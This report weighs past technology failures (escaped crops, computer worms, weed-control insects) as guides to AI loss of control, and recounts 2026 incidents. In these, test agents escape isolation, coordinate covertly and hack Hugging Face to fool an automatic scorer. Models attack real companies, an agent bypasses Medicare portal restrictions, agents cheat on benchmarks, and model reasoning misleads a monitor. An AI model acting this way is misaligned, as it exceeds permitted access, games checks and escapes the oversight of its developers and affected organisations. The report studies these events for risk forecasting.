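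Most of these incidents involve a weaker kind of spread than the honeybee's. Mixed-up grain travels because people ship and plant it, and they can often clear it by testing their seed. A modified lawn grass that escaped from an Oregon field trial in 2003 spread more like the bees did. Researchers found it growing wild up to 3.8 kilometres away, and it has since crossed with another grass. Modified oilseed rape also grows wild in Canada and around Japanese ports. The review does not assess whether any of this harmed the environment or people's health.

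The register can't be used to calculate an escape rate, because many countries don't publish lists of their field trials. It also records only what someone tested for. Germany, the United States, France and Britain report the most incidents, although Brazil and Argentina grow far more modified crops than the three European countries. Outside laboratories may have no usable test for an experimental variety.

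### Computer worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without anyone's help. Its creators release it on purpose, so only unplanned spread or disruption counts as loss of control. Three well-documented cases follow.

| Worm | Intended scope | Actual spread | Cost | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Many networked computers, without disrupting them | About 6,000 computers | $100,000 to $10 million | Programmers circulated fixes within days |
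| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Equipment at an Iranian uranium plant | About 100,000 computers in more than 100 countries | No reliable total | Software fixes, and a built-in stop date in 2012 |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Probably organisations in Ukraine | Organisations in more than 60 countries | About $10 billion | Spread faded within days, and victims rebuilt their networks |

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wanted his worm to spread unnoticed. It checked each computer for an existing copy, but Morris feared that administrators would block it by faking one, so he had the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. This was often enough that copies piled up on the same machines until the machines stopped working. The figure of 6,000 infected computers is a guess, a tenth of the roughly 60,000 computers thought to be on the internet at the time.

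Stuxnet, a worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, spread far beyond its target but did little elsewhere, because its developers had programmed it to sabotage only one particular arrangement of industrial controllers. It probably wrecked about a thousand centrifuges in Iran, and nobody has reported physical damage at any other site.

The American and British governments blame Russian military intelligence for NotPetya, a worm sent out through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It infected multinational companies with offices in Ukraine and spread through their internal networks within hours, wiping computers. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. Outsiders don't know whether the attackers expected this or did not care, so NotPetya is an uncertain case of losing control. The worm soon stopped spreading, partly because it disabled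 the machines it was spreading from.

These three worms don't give us a rate, because nobody knows how many worms people have released. A worm that fails to spread usually leaves no record, and a government whose worm stays inside its target has good reason to keep it secret. These three are famous because they spread. If ten others had stayed within their intended limits, the share that escaped would be 23%, and if a thousand had, it would be 0.3%. It is also unclear how to measure exposure, since a worm released in 1988 could reach about 60,000 computers and one released today could reach billions.

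### Organisms released to control weeds

Governments have released insects and other natural enemies of invasive plants for more than 150 years. Specialists keep a worldwide catalogue of these releases, whereas no such record exists for computer worms. *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019) used the catalogue to trace 457 species, nearly all insects, through 1,517 releases up to 2008. Sixty of the species, or 13%, attacked plants other than the target weed or its weedy relatives.

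Much of this damage was brief, or stopped when the weed became scarce. Hinz and colleagues found only two agents, both weevils that eat thistle seeds, that might be reducing whole populations of another plant. In *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, Suckling and Sforza (2014) counted four such agents out of 512, including the same two weevils. That is 0.8%, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 2%. Both reviews could miss damage that nobody looked for, and few studies have measured effects on whole plant populations. Suckling and Sforza reply that a serious decline would probably have been noticed.

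Hinz and colleagues' worst case is the cactus moth. Caribbean governments released it in 1957 to control native prickly pears, which they regarded as weeds. It later reached Florida, either on its own or in shipments of nursery plants, and now threatens a critically endangered cactus there. Hinz and colleagues think people should have foreseen its arrival. The release was legal, but it exposed the United States to the moth without the country having any part in the decision.

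### How much of the difference is due to screening?

The harm rates for screened releases and other introductions are not directly comparable. Four of 512 screened agents caused serious harm, compared with 22% of established alien invertebrates, but only the first figure counts species that died out after arrival. According to the US National Academies, only about a third of insects chosen as control agents establish themselves, which would be about 170 of the 512. The comparison also depends on how harm is defined.

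| Harm to plants other than the target | Agents | Share of 512 released | Share of 170 established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded effect | 43 | 8.4% | 25% |
| Clear feeding damage or worse | 10 | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| Decline of a plant population | 4 | 0.8% | 2.4% |

Under the two stricter definitions of harm, established weed-control agents were about four to nine times less likely to do harm than alien invertebrates in general, but under the loosest definition they had no advantage. The gap would be wider if weed-control agents establish more than a third of the time.

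Some of that gap would exist without any testing, because researchers look for insects that eat one kind of plant, while a stowaway can eat almost anything. Deliberate releases can also be more likely to establish, even if they are less likely to do harm. In *Global analysis of factors affecting the outcome of freshwater fish introductions*, 76% of introductions succeeded when people wanted the fish to establish, compared with 57% when that was not their aim.

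Changes over time within weed control are better evidence about screening, because they compare one group of chosen insects with another. Before 1960, researchers tested agents only on crops, if at all. They then began testing them on close relatives of the weed too, and from about 1990 on more of the native plants in the country of release. The share of agents that attacked other plants fell from 18.2% before 1960 to 9.9% after 1990, though chance could just about explain that drop. The share that could live on another plant indefinitely fell from 12% to 1%.

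Factors other than better tests could also explain the lower rate among later agents. Their effects have had less time to appear, and regulators have become stricter about what they approve. Some countries have also reused agents that had already proved safe elsewhere, which lowers the rate per release. Nobody releases the rejected candidates, so we can't observe how many would have done harm. Suckling and Sforza cite evidence that laboratory tests overstate some risks. If so, at least a few of the rejected candidates were probably safe.

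The individual failures are better evidence of how well the tests work. Hinz and colleagues identified 62 kinds of attack that earlier evidence had not predicted, and in 58 of them nobody had tested the plant in question. They count only four in which the plant had passed the test and the agent attacked it anyway. This slightly understates the tests' failures, because it leaves out one of the two harmful thistle weevils, which passed limited tests on native thistles before its release in Canada in 1990. They class its attacks as predictable because the insect was known to eat several related plants in Europe.

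The other weevil was introduced to North America in the 1960s after tests showed it was safe for crops. Researchers had tested it on only one native thistle, and only in feeding trials with adult insects. It did no serious harm to crops, but at least one native thistle has declined.

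## What does AI's own record of control failures show?

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly left test environments or entered other organisations' computers without permission. An agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a task over many steps, such as searching for information and running code. Nobody has reported great harm from any of these cases. But developers often learned of them weeks or months later, and most of the evidence comes from the companies that ran the agents.

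### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them in an isolated environment and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got past the isolation and reached the internet, starting on July 8. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its dataset servers, obtained credentials for its live systems and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

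METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents joined the attack. Press accounts differ on the number, and SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* described a single agent that broke free. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They learned that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and the 700 that joined the attack were among them. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

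Accounts of the motive differ too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that they broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The test designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be attacked in the way the rules required. Agents given these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. METR's figure of 1,200 agents is fairly secure because it comes from a simple text search. Its account of the motive is less certain because the investigators had to rely on AI programs to read most of the transcripts, and those programs made mistakes.

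Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, three days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems. On July 20, nine days after the break-in started, OpenAI linked this activity to the break-in, told Hugging Face and began to contain the agents. By then the attack had largely faded without anyone stepping in to stop it, because many of the agents' runs had ended on July 12 for reasons METR could not establish.

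Earlier signs had appeared in May, when agents working on other tasks began leaving messages for one another. By May 26 some had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed at about that time. On June 27 staff found the agents' messages after an automatic alert and decided the test could continue. In early July agents overloaded an internal server they had taken over. OpenAI shut it down, made some repairs and restarted its tests on July 7, and the agents found another way out the next day.

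OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. They resemble the precursors that American nuclear regulators collect, except that nobody was scoring them for what they might lead to. The alarms had worked, but the incident responders did not yet understand the agents' messages.

### Other cases from 2026

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open.

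In one incident, a model attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside computers within about an hour. In the third, a model broke into a company's application, identified the target as real and stopped. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third.

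A later assessment by Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, and revised the explanation. In July the company had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that everything they encountered was simulated. It now thinks the models read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This matters for prediction because a reckless model may do damage wherever a barrier fails, even after engineers have corrected the faulty connection behind one incident.

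The Australian case became public in September. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that an OpenAI agent entered the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, in June. It was looking up public spending on medicine and bypassed the access restrictions it met. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, the agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The portal held aggregate statistics, and neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

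BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told Australia on September 10, in a message to a general inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese warned that the agent might also have affected three other government sites. Officials quoted by BOL News said the agent had used only public information on those sites, as it was entitled to.

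Google has also disclosed that its Gemini model entered three companies' systems during tests in May, The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* reports. The article counts Google as at least the fourth major developer to acknowledge such an incident this year, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI had another escape in September, when a research model gained limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

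These cases involve different kinds of failure. OpenAI's agents broke through a working barrier in July, whereas in Anthropic's tests people had left the barrier open. The agent on the Medicare portal apparently had permission to browse the internet, and the barrier it crossed belonged to someone else, so a strict count of escapes would leave this case out. It still counts as loss of control, because OpenAI did not intend the access and did not learn of it for about two months.

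### What rate can be calculated?

In its first search, Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 test runs where Claude could have reached the internet. That is one per 47,000 runs, with a 95% interval from 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000. But the choice of denominator creates much more uncertainty than the small number of incidents. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking, and found only the same three incidents and the one from January. The rate per transcript is about 2,600 times lower than the rate per run in the first search.

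| Unit of exposure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude test run that could have reached the internet | 3 incidents in 141,006 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Claude transcript with signs of internet access | 4 incidents in 9.2 million | 1 in 2.3 million |
| Claude transcript of any kind | 4 incidents in 481 million | 1 in 120 million |
| Agent in OpenAI's July tests | About 700 attackers in tens of thousands | About 1% to 4% |
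| Major developer in 2026 | At least 4, out of perhaps 10 | At least 40% |

None of the Claude figures measures how likely a model is to misbehave when it gets the chance. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the incidents, including a task that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The gap between 80% and 1 in 47,000 suggests that very few of the original runs combined an open connection with such a task. The low rate therefore mostly reflects how rarely the set-up went wrong, and it could rise quickly if faulty set-ups became common.

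The OpenAI figure has the opposite problem, because the 700 agents recruited and instructed one another and so were no more independent than the three reactors at Fukushima. The July attack therefore counts as one event when estimating how often a batch of tests goes wrong. The number 700 is useful as evidence of how far a failure can spread among agents.

Agent-hours would be a better unit than runs, because an agent that works for longer has more opportunities to cause an incident. The seven Claude runs behind the four incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, but Anthropic's figures do not include total hours. If the average run in the first search lasted one hour and the risk per hour were constant, a 20-hour run would have a 1 in 2,350 chance of an incident. The rate per run would then rise as developers set longer tasks, even if the models behaved no worse.

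Counting by developer discards nearly all the detail. If ten companies were doing comparable work, the four with incidents would give a rate of 40%, with an interval from 12% to 74%; if only four were, the rate would be 100%. Either way, it is no longer unusual for a leading developer to have had an incident, but the rate can't be used to predict how many incidents will happen next year.

The nearest thing to a published rate for ordinary use comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group. It found 698 incidents of deceptive or disobedient behaviour in more than 180,000 transcripts that people shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026, according to OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*. That is about 0.4%, and incidents rose 4.9-fold over the six months. But people tend to post a conversation because something odd happened in it, so the share among all conversations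 is probably far lower. The increase may be partly due to more people using agents.

### Why the count is biased in both directions

Some features of the record make AI look less controllable than it is in ordinary use. Most of the incidents, for example, happened in tests that asked a model to break into something. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that researchers told Claude Mythos Preview to try to leave its restricted environment, and it succeeded. This is evidence of what the model can do, but not of how often it would try without being asked.

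The developers had also removed safeguards that their public products have. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and OpenAI concluded that its production safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face attack. Both companies ran these tests themselves, after the incidents. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

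Agents also overstep in ordinary use, though the known examples are milder. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government security agency, highlighted an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes too far ahead and removed another customer from a waiting list. Developers will keep testing their most capable models without safeguards to find out what the models can do. A rate from such tests applies to the next round of tests but not to a public chatbot.

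The record also omits some incidents because disclosure is mostly voluntary. For example, Ynetnews' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had taken over a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI did not disclose this until Reuters reported it.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows how uneven disclosure can distort comparisons between companies. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests, 21 in documents that Anthropic publishes about its models and three in an OpenAI blog post. Companies supplied the other two anonymously. Anthropic's share reflects how much it publishes, so it isn't evidence that its models behave worse. METR also warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

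Late detection leaves the most recent part of any count incomplete.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer found it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From July 11 | July 19 | 8 days |
| Medicare portal | June | August | 2 months |
| Claude, first three incidents | From April | July 24 | Up to 3 months |
| Claude, fourth incident | January | August | 7 months |

The delays also make trends hard to interpret. Anthropic began searching because of the Hugging Face case, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a wider review that the same case had helped prompt. The cluster of disclosures between July and September is therefore partly a result of increased searching. Nobody knows how many such incidents a similar search would have found in 2025.

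We can't calculate the net effect of these biases. Tests without safeguards have probably produced more incidents than have been disclosed. The incident rate in those tests is probably higher than the rate in supervised everyday use.

### What the incident databases count

Public databases collect many more events, but they were not designed to measure loss of control. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page lists the Medicare breach as Incident 1707. It also lists Incident 1193, in which the consultancy Deloitte gave the government a report with apparently invented citations. Both may be worth recording, but a total that includes both does not clearly show how often agents escape.

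The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to write entries from news reports. Two entries dated August 10 cover much the same break-ins, but they differ on whether harm occurred. The reasoning in OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) refers to an absence of realised harm, while OECD's *AI Models Cause Security Breaches, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) treats the hacking as direct harm. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers Anthropic's incidents again, so a count of entries partly measures how long journalists kept reporting on the same incidents.

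Neither database records how much AI activity took place, so neither can provide an escape rate. Both also miss unreported incidents, which limits any forecast that fits a curve to the deaths they record. METR has proposed that AI companies log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder. Such logs would provide a rate only if companies also published the number of runs or hours the logs cover.

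### Records with a known denominator

Some AI records have a clear denominator but measure something other than loss of control. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

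The results vary widely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a rate of 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Every model faced the same scenarios, so these differences are better evidence about the models than any comparison of disclosed incidents.

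The absolute rates depend on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 has a cheating rate of 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, compared with 4.1% on Gray Swan's test. It is also unknown how many opportunities to cheat arise in real work, though Gray Swan points out in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that agents meet them many times a day. An agent with 100 opportunities a day and a 0.8% rate would still cheat about four times every five days on average.

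OpenAI's first place on this benchmark in December does not show that its internal tests are now the least likely to produce an escape. Gray Swan files the benchmark under "loss of control", but it measures cheating, which is at most a possible cause of losing control. An agent can cheat without leaving its environment, while its operators can still end the run at any time. The ranking also covers released models, whereas an unreleased prototype did most of the damage in July.

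Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has a much larger record. In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Miles driven and injury crashes are both well-defined measures, but the result depends on which human drivers Waymo chose for comparison.

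Injury crashes are the wrong outcome for estimating loss of control, however. They can include crashes in which another driver hits a car that is working as intended, and they leave out cases in which a car ignores its operators but nobody is hurt. The crash record is good evidence that an AI system can do a narrow job more safely than people do. It can't be converted into a rate for agents that write code and use the internet, because the cars and the agents share no unit of exposure or type of failure.

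### How far the incidents went

The 2026 cases show that AI agents can escape and have done so at more than one company. They provide much less evidence about the consequences of an escape. All the known damage is far below the $1.4 billion threshold between a Deviation and Bounded loss of control in Apollo Research's scheme, and no agent is known to have kept running somewhere its developer could not reach.

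Even if we count about a dozen escapes, none of which spread too far to be recalled, the chance that any one escape would spread that far could be as high as 22%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The real uncertainty is greater because several of the cases had a common cause. For example, all four Claude incidents came from tests built by one outside partner.

How the incidents ended is not very reassuring either. The agents were trying to complete tests, and they ran on computers the developers controlled, so they stopped when their runs ended. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task. A system that was trying to stay free would not stop just because its run ended, and the record includes no such case, so it can't show how hard such a system would be to contain.

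METR assessed agents in February and March 2026, before the summer's events, and judged that they were far from able to keep a rogue copy running against a determined effort to shut it down. According to METR's later investigation, agents had obtained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure by July 19. METR did not examine that episode. It may be more relevant to escalation than the break-in at Hugging Face, because an agent that controls the machines it runs on is harder to switch off.

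A study by Britain's AI Security Institute found that more capable models were no more likely to cheat than weaker ones, CyberScoop reports. If the same is true of escapes, each escape could do more damage as models become more capable, even if escapes became no more frequent. A count of past incidents would not show that increase in damage.

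## Which past cases should AI be compared with?

Before applying a past accident rate to AI, a forecaster must decide which past cases AI resembles. In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class. *Reviving Frequentism* (Hubert, 2020) traces it to the logician John Venn, who asked how likely a 50-year-old man called John Smith was to live to 61. If Smith is also English and has tuberculosis, the survival rates for 50-year-olds, for Englishmen and for people with tuberculosis will all differ.

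### The narrowest class with enough data

Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class with adequate statistics. *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 2013) illustrates it with an upcoming New York Mets home baseball game, with Dwight Gooden pitching and Keith Hernandez batting. A forecaster who has records for home games and for Gooden's home games, but none involving Hernandez, should use the records for Gooden's home games.

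A narrower class is more relevant but contains fewer cases. Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that a new laboratory studying an airborne virus will have a staff infection in its first ten years.

| Class | Laboratories with an infection | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All laboratories | 40 of 1,000 | 4% | 3% to 5% |
| Those studying airborne viruses | 6 of 60 | 10% | 4% to 21% |
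| Those also using the same new design | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% to 52% |

Reichenbach's rule does not define "adequate". Loui describes a more exact version by the philosopher Henry Kyburg, in which the narrower class is used unless its interval contains the whole interval of the wider class. The 60 laboratories therefore take precedence over the five of the new design, because the interval for the five contains the interval for the 60 and is merely vaguer. The 60 also take precedence over the 1,000, because the range from 4% to 21% does not contain the range from 3% to 5%. The forecaster should use 4% to 21%.

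This works because each class in the example lies inside the one before. Most of the main candidates for AI only partly overlap. Only some hazardous technologies copy themselves, and some things that copy themselves, such as muskrats, are not technologies. If two overlapping classes give conflicting figures, Kyburg's rule is to use neither and look for a third. The natural third class is hazardous technologies that copy themselves, but it has few members apart from computer worms and laboratory pathogens, and both have poor records.

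Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the main interpretations of probability each have their own version of the problem. These include frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies, which many philosophers blame for the problem, and the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. According to Hubert, Hájek thinks a few theories escape, such as a radical subjectivism that accepts almost any consistent set of beliefs, but only because they give no guidance on what to believe. So someone who calls a 5% chance of AI catastrophe a personal judgement still has to explain why the evidence favours 5% over 0.5%.

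Richard von Mises, an early frequentist, denied that an event such as winning a particular battle has a probability. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) argues instead that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On this account, a probability is the output of a prediction method, and people can choose a method that is calibrated on the events they care about, meaning that it predicts roughly the right number of them. A life insurer with thousands of customers can check this every year. But Höltgen accepts that calibration is too much to hope for when someone makes only a few very serious decisions. The approach could therefore help with AI escapes, which are becoming frequent enough to check, but not with an AI catastrophe.

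### The main candidates

The broadest candidate class is all new technologies. Freitas-Groff suggests that superhuman AI may fit most obviously among past inventions. Most inventions never threatened anyone, so this comparison makes catastrophe look unlikely. But it also means treating AI as an average invention, although people worry about AI because of features that most inventions lack.

The comparison is more relevant if the class includes only hazardous technologies, those that people feared in advance. But Freitas-Groff acknowledges that deciding which technologies belong is subjective, and that the estimate depends heavily on the prior because none of them has caused human extinction.

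Another option is to compare AI with things that copy themselves. The computer scientist Bill Joy did this in *Wired* in 2000, arguing that robots, engineered organisms and tiny self-replicating machines share a danger that bombs lack, because they can multiply. Introduced species provide a large record of such spread. However, these species do not plan, so we can't use their record to judge how hard it would be to remove something that was deliberately trying to survive.

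**More capable species.** Many arguments about AI risk liken superhuman AI to humans, and humans to the animals they displaced. Freitas-Groff takes this comparison seriously because the arguments are usually about intelligence in general. If any intelligent agent tends to seek resources and protect itself, past species should show the same tendency. The main objections are that species may die out for biological reasons with no parallel in AI, and that humans may differ from AI in important ways. Mammoths, for example, did not design or train the humans who hunted them. Freitas-Groff finds that the more weight people give to humanity's effect on animals, the more worried about AI they should be.

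Past AI systems are the only comparison class whose members work the same way as the systems in question. Freitas-Groff calls AI's own record perhaps the second most natural choice, after previous technologies, but warns that extrapolating from today's incidents to extinction is difficult to defend. Freitas-Groff also considers consumer products with serious defects, and governments and corporations, which are in some sense more intelligent than the individuals in them.

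### Failed predictions of doom

People can also compare warnings about AI with the many earlier prophecies that the world would end. Those prophecies have always been wrong, so perhaps the warnings about AI deserve little credit. A user called taw made a broader version of this argument on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. According to Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, taw classed the idea that AI will transform the world with other beliefs in a coming new world, good or evil, and gave that class a success rate of 0%.

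That figure depends on which predictions are counted. Someone who predicted in the early 19th century that steam power would remake society was right. If we leave out such predictions because they now look sensible, the remaining ones are bound to have failed.

Past predictions of extinction are also subject to an observation selection effect, because nobody would be left to count one that came true. Suppose that 20 past threats each had a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. Humanity would survive all 20 only 12% of the time, but any survivors would find 20 failed predictions, just as they would if every threat had been imaginary, so they couldn't use those failures to tell the two cases apart. This objection is much weaker for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because most people would survive to record it, so failed predictions of famine or nuclear war on that scale are real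 evidence.

But failed predictions of doom are mainly evidence about the people who make such predictions. A prophecy based on scripture has no causal connection with the behaviour of AI systems, so its failure is not evidence about whether those systems are safe. The record of failure is a good reason to ignore a bare assertion that AI will destroy humanity, but not a good reason to ignore an argument that describes how this would happen and can be checked step by step.

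Warnings about particular products and diseases are a closer comparison, and false alarms seem rarer among them than critics suggest. In a 2013 study for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms. They accepted only four as false alarms, meaning that regulators had acted against a risk that proved not to justify it: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of American maize. Most of the others involved real risks, unsettled science or alarms that had not led to any regulation.

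The study shows that lists of alleged false alarms are unreliable. It does not show that only 5% of all warnings are false, because Hansen and Tickner started from cases that someone had already called false alarms. They also did not count a warning as a false alarm if scientists still disagreed about it or regulators had ignored it. To find the true rate, researchers would have to record warnings as people made them, then wait a long time for the outcomes.

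### The debate over the outside view

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued about these comparisons since at least 2005, when Yudkowsky wrote on a mailing list that no past situation was similar enough to support an outside view of when AI would arrive. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that one could collect predictions of events supposedly unlike anything before and see how often they came true. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what this class would contain when he chose it, and asked why not use predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson agreed that excluding cases because of their effect on the result would cause bias. But he argued that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on them, just as simple linear models often beat expert intuition even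 though the world is not linear.

Hanson later compared AI with earlier jumps in growth. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters every 230,000 years and the number of farmers every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Each mode of growth was roughly 60 to 270 times faster than the one before. Another jump of that size would cut the economy's doubling time to between three and 14 weeks, though Hanson himself projected one to two weeks.

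Yudkowsky called this kind of argument "reference class tennis". He could put self-improving AI in a class with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and conclude that any forecast based on past trends would be far too cautious. His comparison would look right if AI then improved itself explosively. A comparison with the invention of agriculture would look right if the whole economy sped up, and one with failed prophecies would look right if nothing happened. Until then, nobody could show which of the three was correct.

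Yudkowsky's larger complaint was that people used the outside view to end conversations, by treating any further argument about AI as a sign of bias. He argued that the experiments behind the outside view did not justify this, because they involved people repeating much the same task. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is when they said they had finished earlier essays. Yudkowsky compared forecasting such a case to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar ones. His test for using the outside view was that the new case should differ from the old ones no more than they differ from one another, and self-improving AI does not meet it.

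In his dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, Yudkowsky (2008) questions the outside view, which makes predictions from similar past cases. Plato argues that life must follow death because waking follows sleep, and an opponent asks why life is not more like a candle, which burns out for good. Neither can prove the other wrong by pointing to more similarities. Yudkowsky therefore prefers to reason about internal causes, which at least produces testable claims. This worked for the engineers who designed the first spacecraft to land on the Moon, but they understood its parts very precisely. Nobody has such a precise understanding of superhuman AI, which does not yet exist. Plato also replies, reasonably, that a poor outside view may still be the best estimate available.

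Hanson answered the 2010 criticism in its comments. He said that he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments, and that calling a type of argument weak is different from trying to end a conversation. He described a continuum from outside views, which rely on concepts that have proved useful in many settings, to inside views, which rely on less tested concepts and longer chains of inference. On this account, the disagreement was about whether "intelligence" and "self-improvement" were reliable enough concepts to support a forecast. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson did not usually try to cut off discussion, but maintained that one of Hanson's posts had done so.

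Yudkowsky's barrel test is probably too strict, because reference classes also seem to help forecast political events, which resemble one another far less than school essays do. But he was right that the experiments provide weaker support for looser comparisons, and comparisons with AI are looser than any that researchers have tested.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in 2021 that people stop using the term "outside view". He had seen them use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, adjusting for a suspected bias and distrusting ideas that sound strange. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, so the other methods were getting credit from experiments that had not tested them. A milder suggestion, associated with the post *model combination and adjustment*, is to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". A forecaster who has to name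 a reference class also has to defend it, though neither change would settle which class to use.

### Does AI extinction have a reference class at all?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI existential risk has no reference class, meaning no set of similar past cases from which to estimate its probability. They accept that no event has a single correct class and that AI differs from other events in "a matter of degree, not kind". Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to future ones. For car accidents, they suggest, the choice of past data might change an estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a class is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock's example is a Greek exit from the eurozone, which a forecaster could treat as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal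 from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction by AI is much harder to compare with past events than even these cases. They reject animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, because none of them is evidence about whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They contrast AI with asteroids, where scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use a physical model to estimate how often large ones occur. No such model connects small AI failures to large ones.

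They are concerned about governments using a probability to justify burdensome rules, such as restrictions on publishing AI models, because the people affected are entitled to a justification that goes beyond a forecaster's intuition. They do not object to academic forecasts of AI risk, and they think past disasters can offer qualitative lessons.

Freitas-Groff accepts that superhuman AI is unprecedented but thinks it fits loosely into several reference classes in which the frequency of catastrophe can at least be bounded. Some of these classes are more plausible than others. This argument is a good reason to collect reference classes, but it does not meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand, because a government can't easily justify a rule with risk estimates that range from negligible to alarming.

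A stronger reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay is that the incidents of 2026 have since provided direct evidence about the first stage, escape. The essay's argument still applies to the later stages, for which nobody has anything like the asteroid model.

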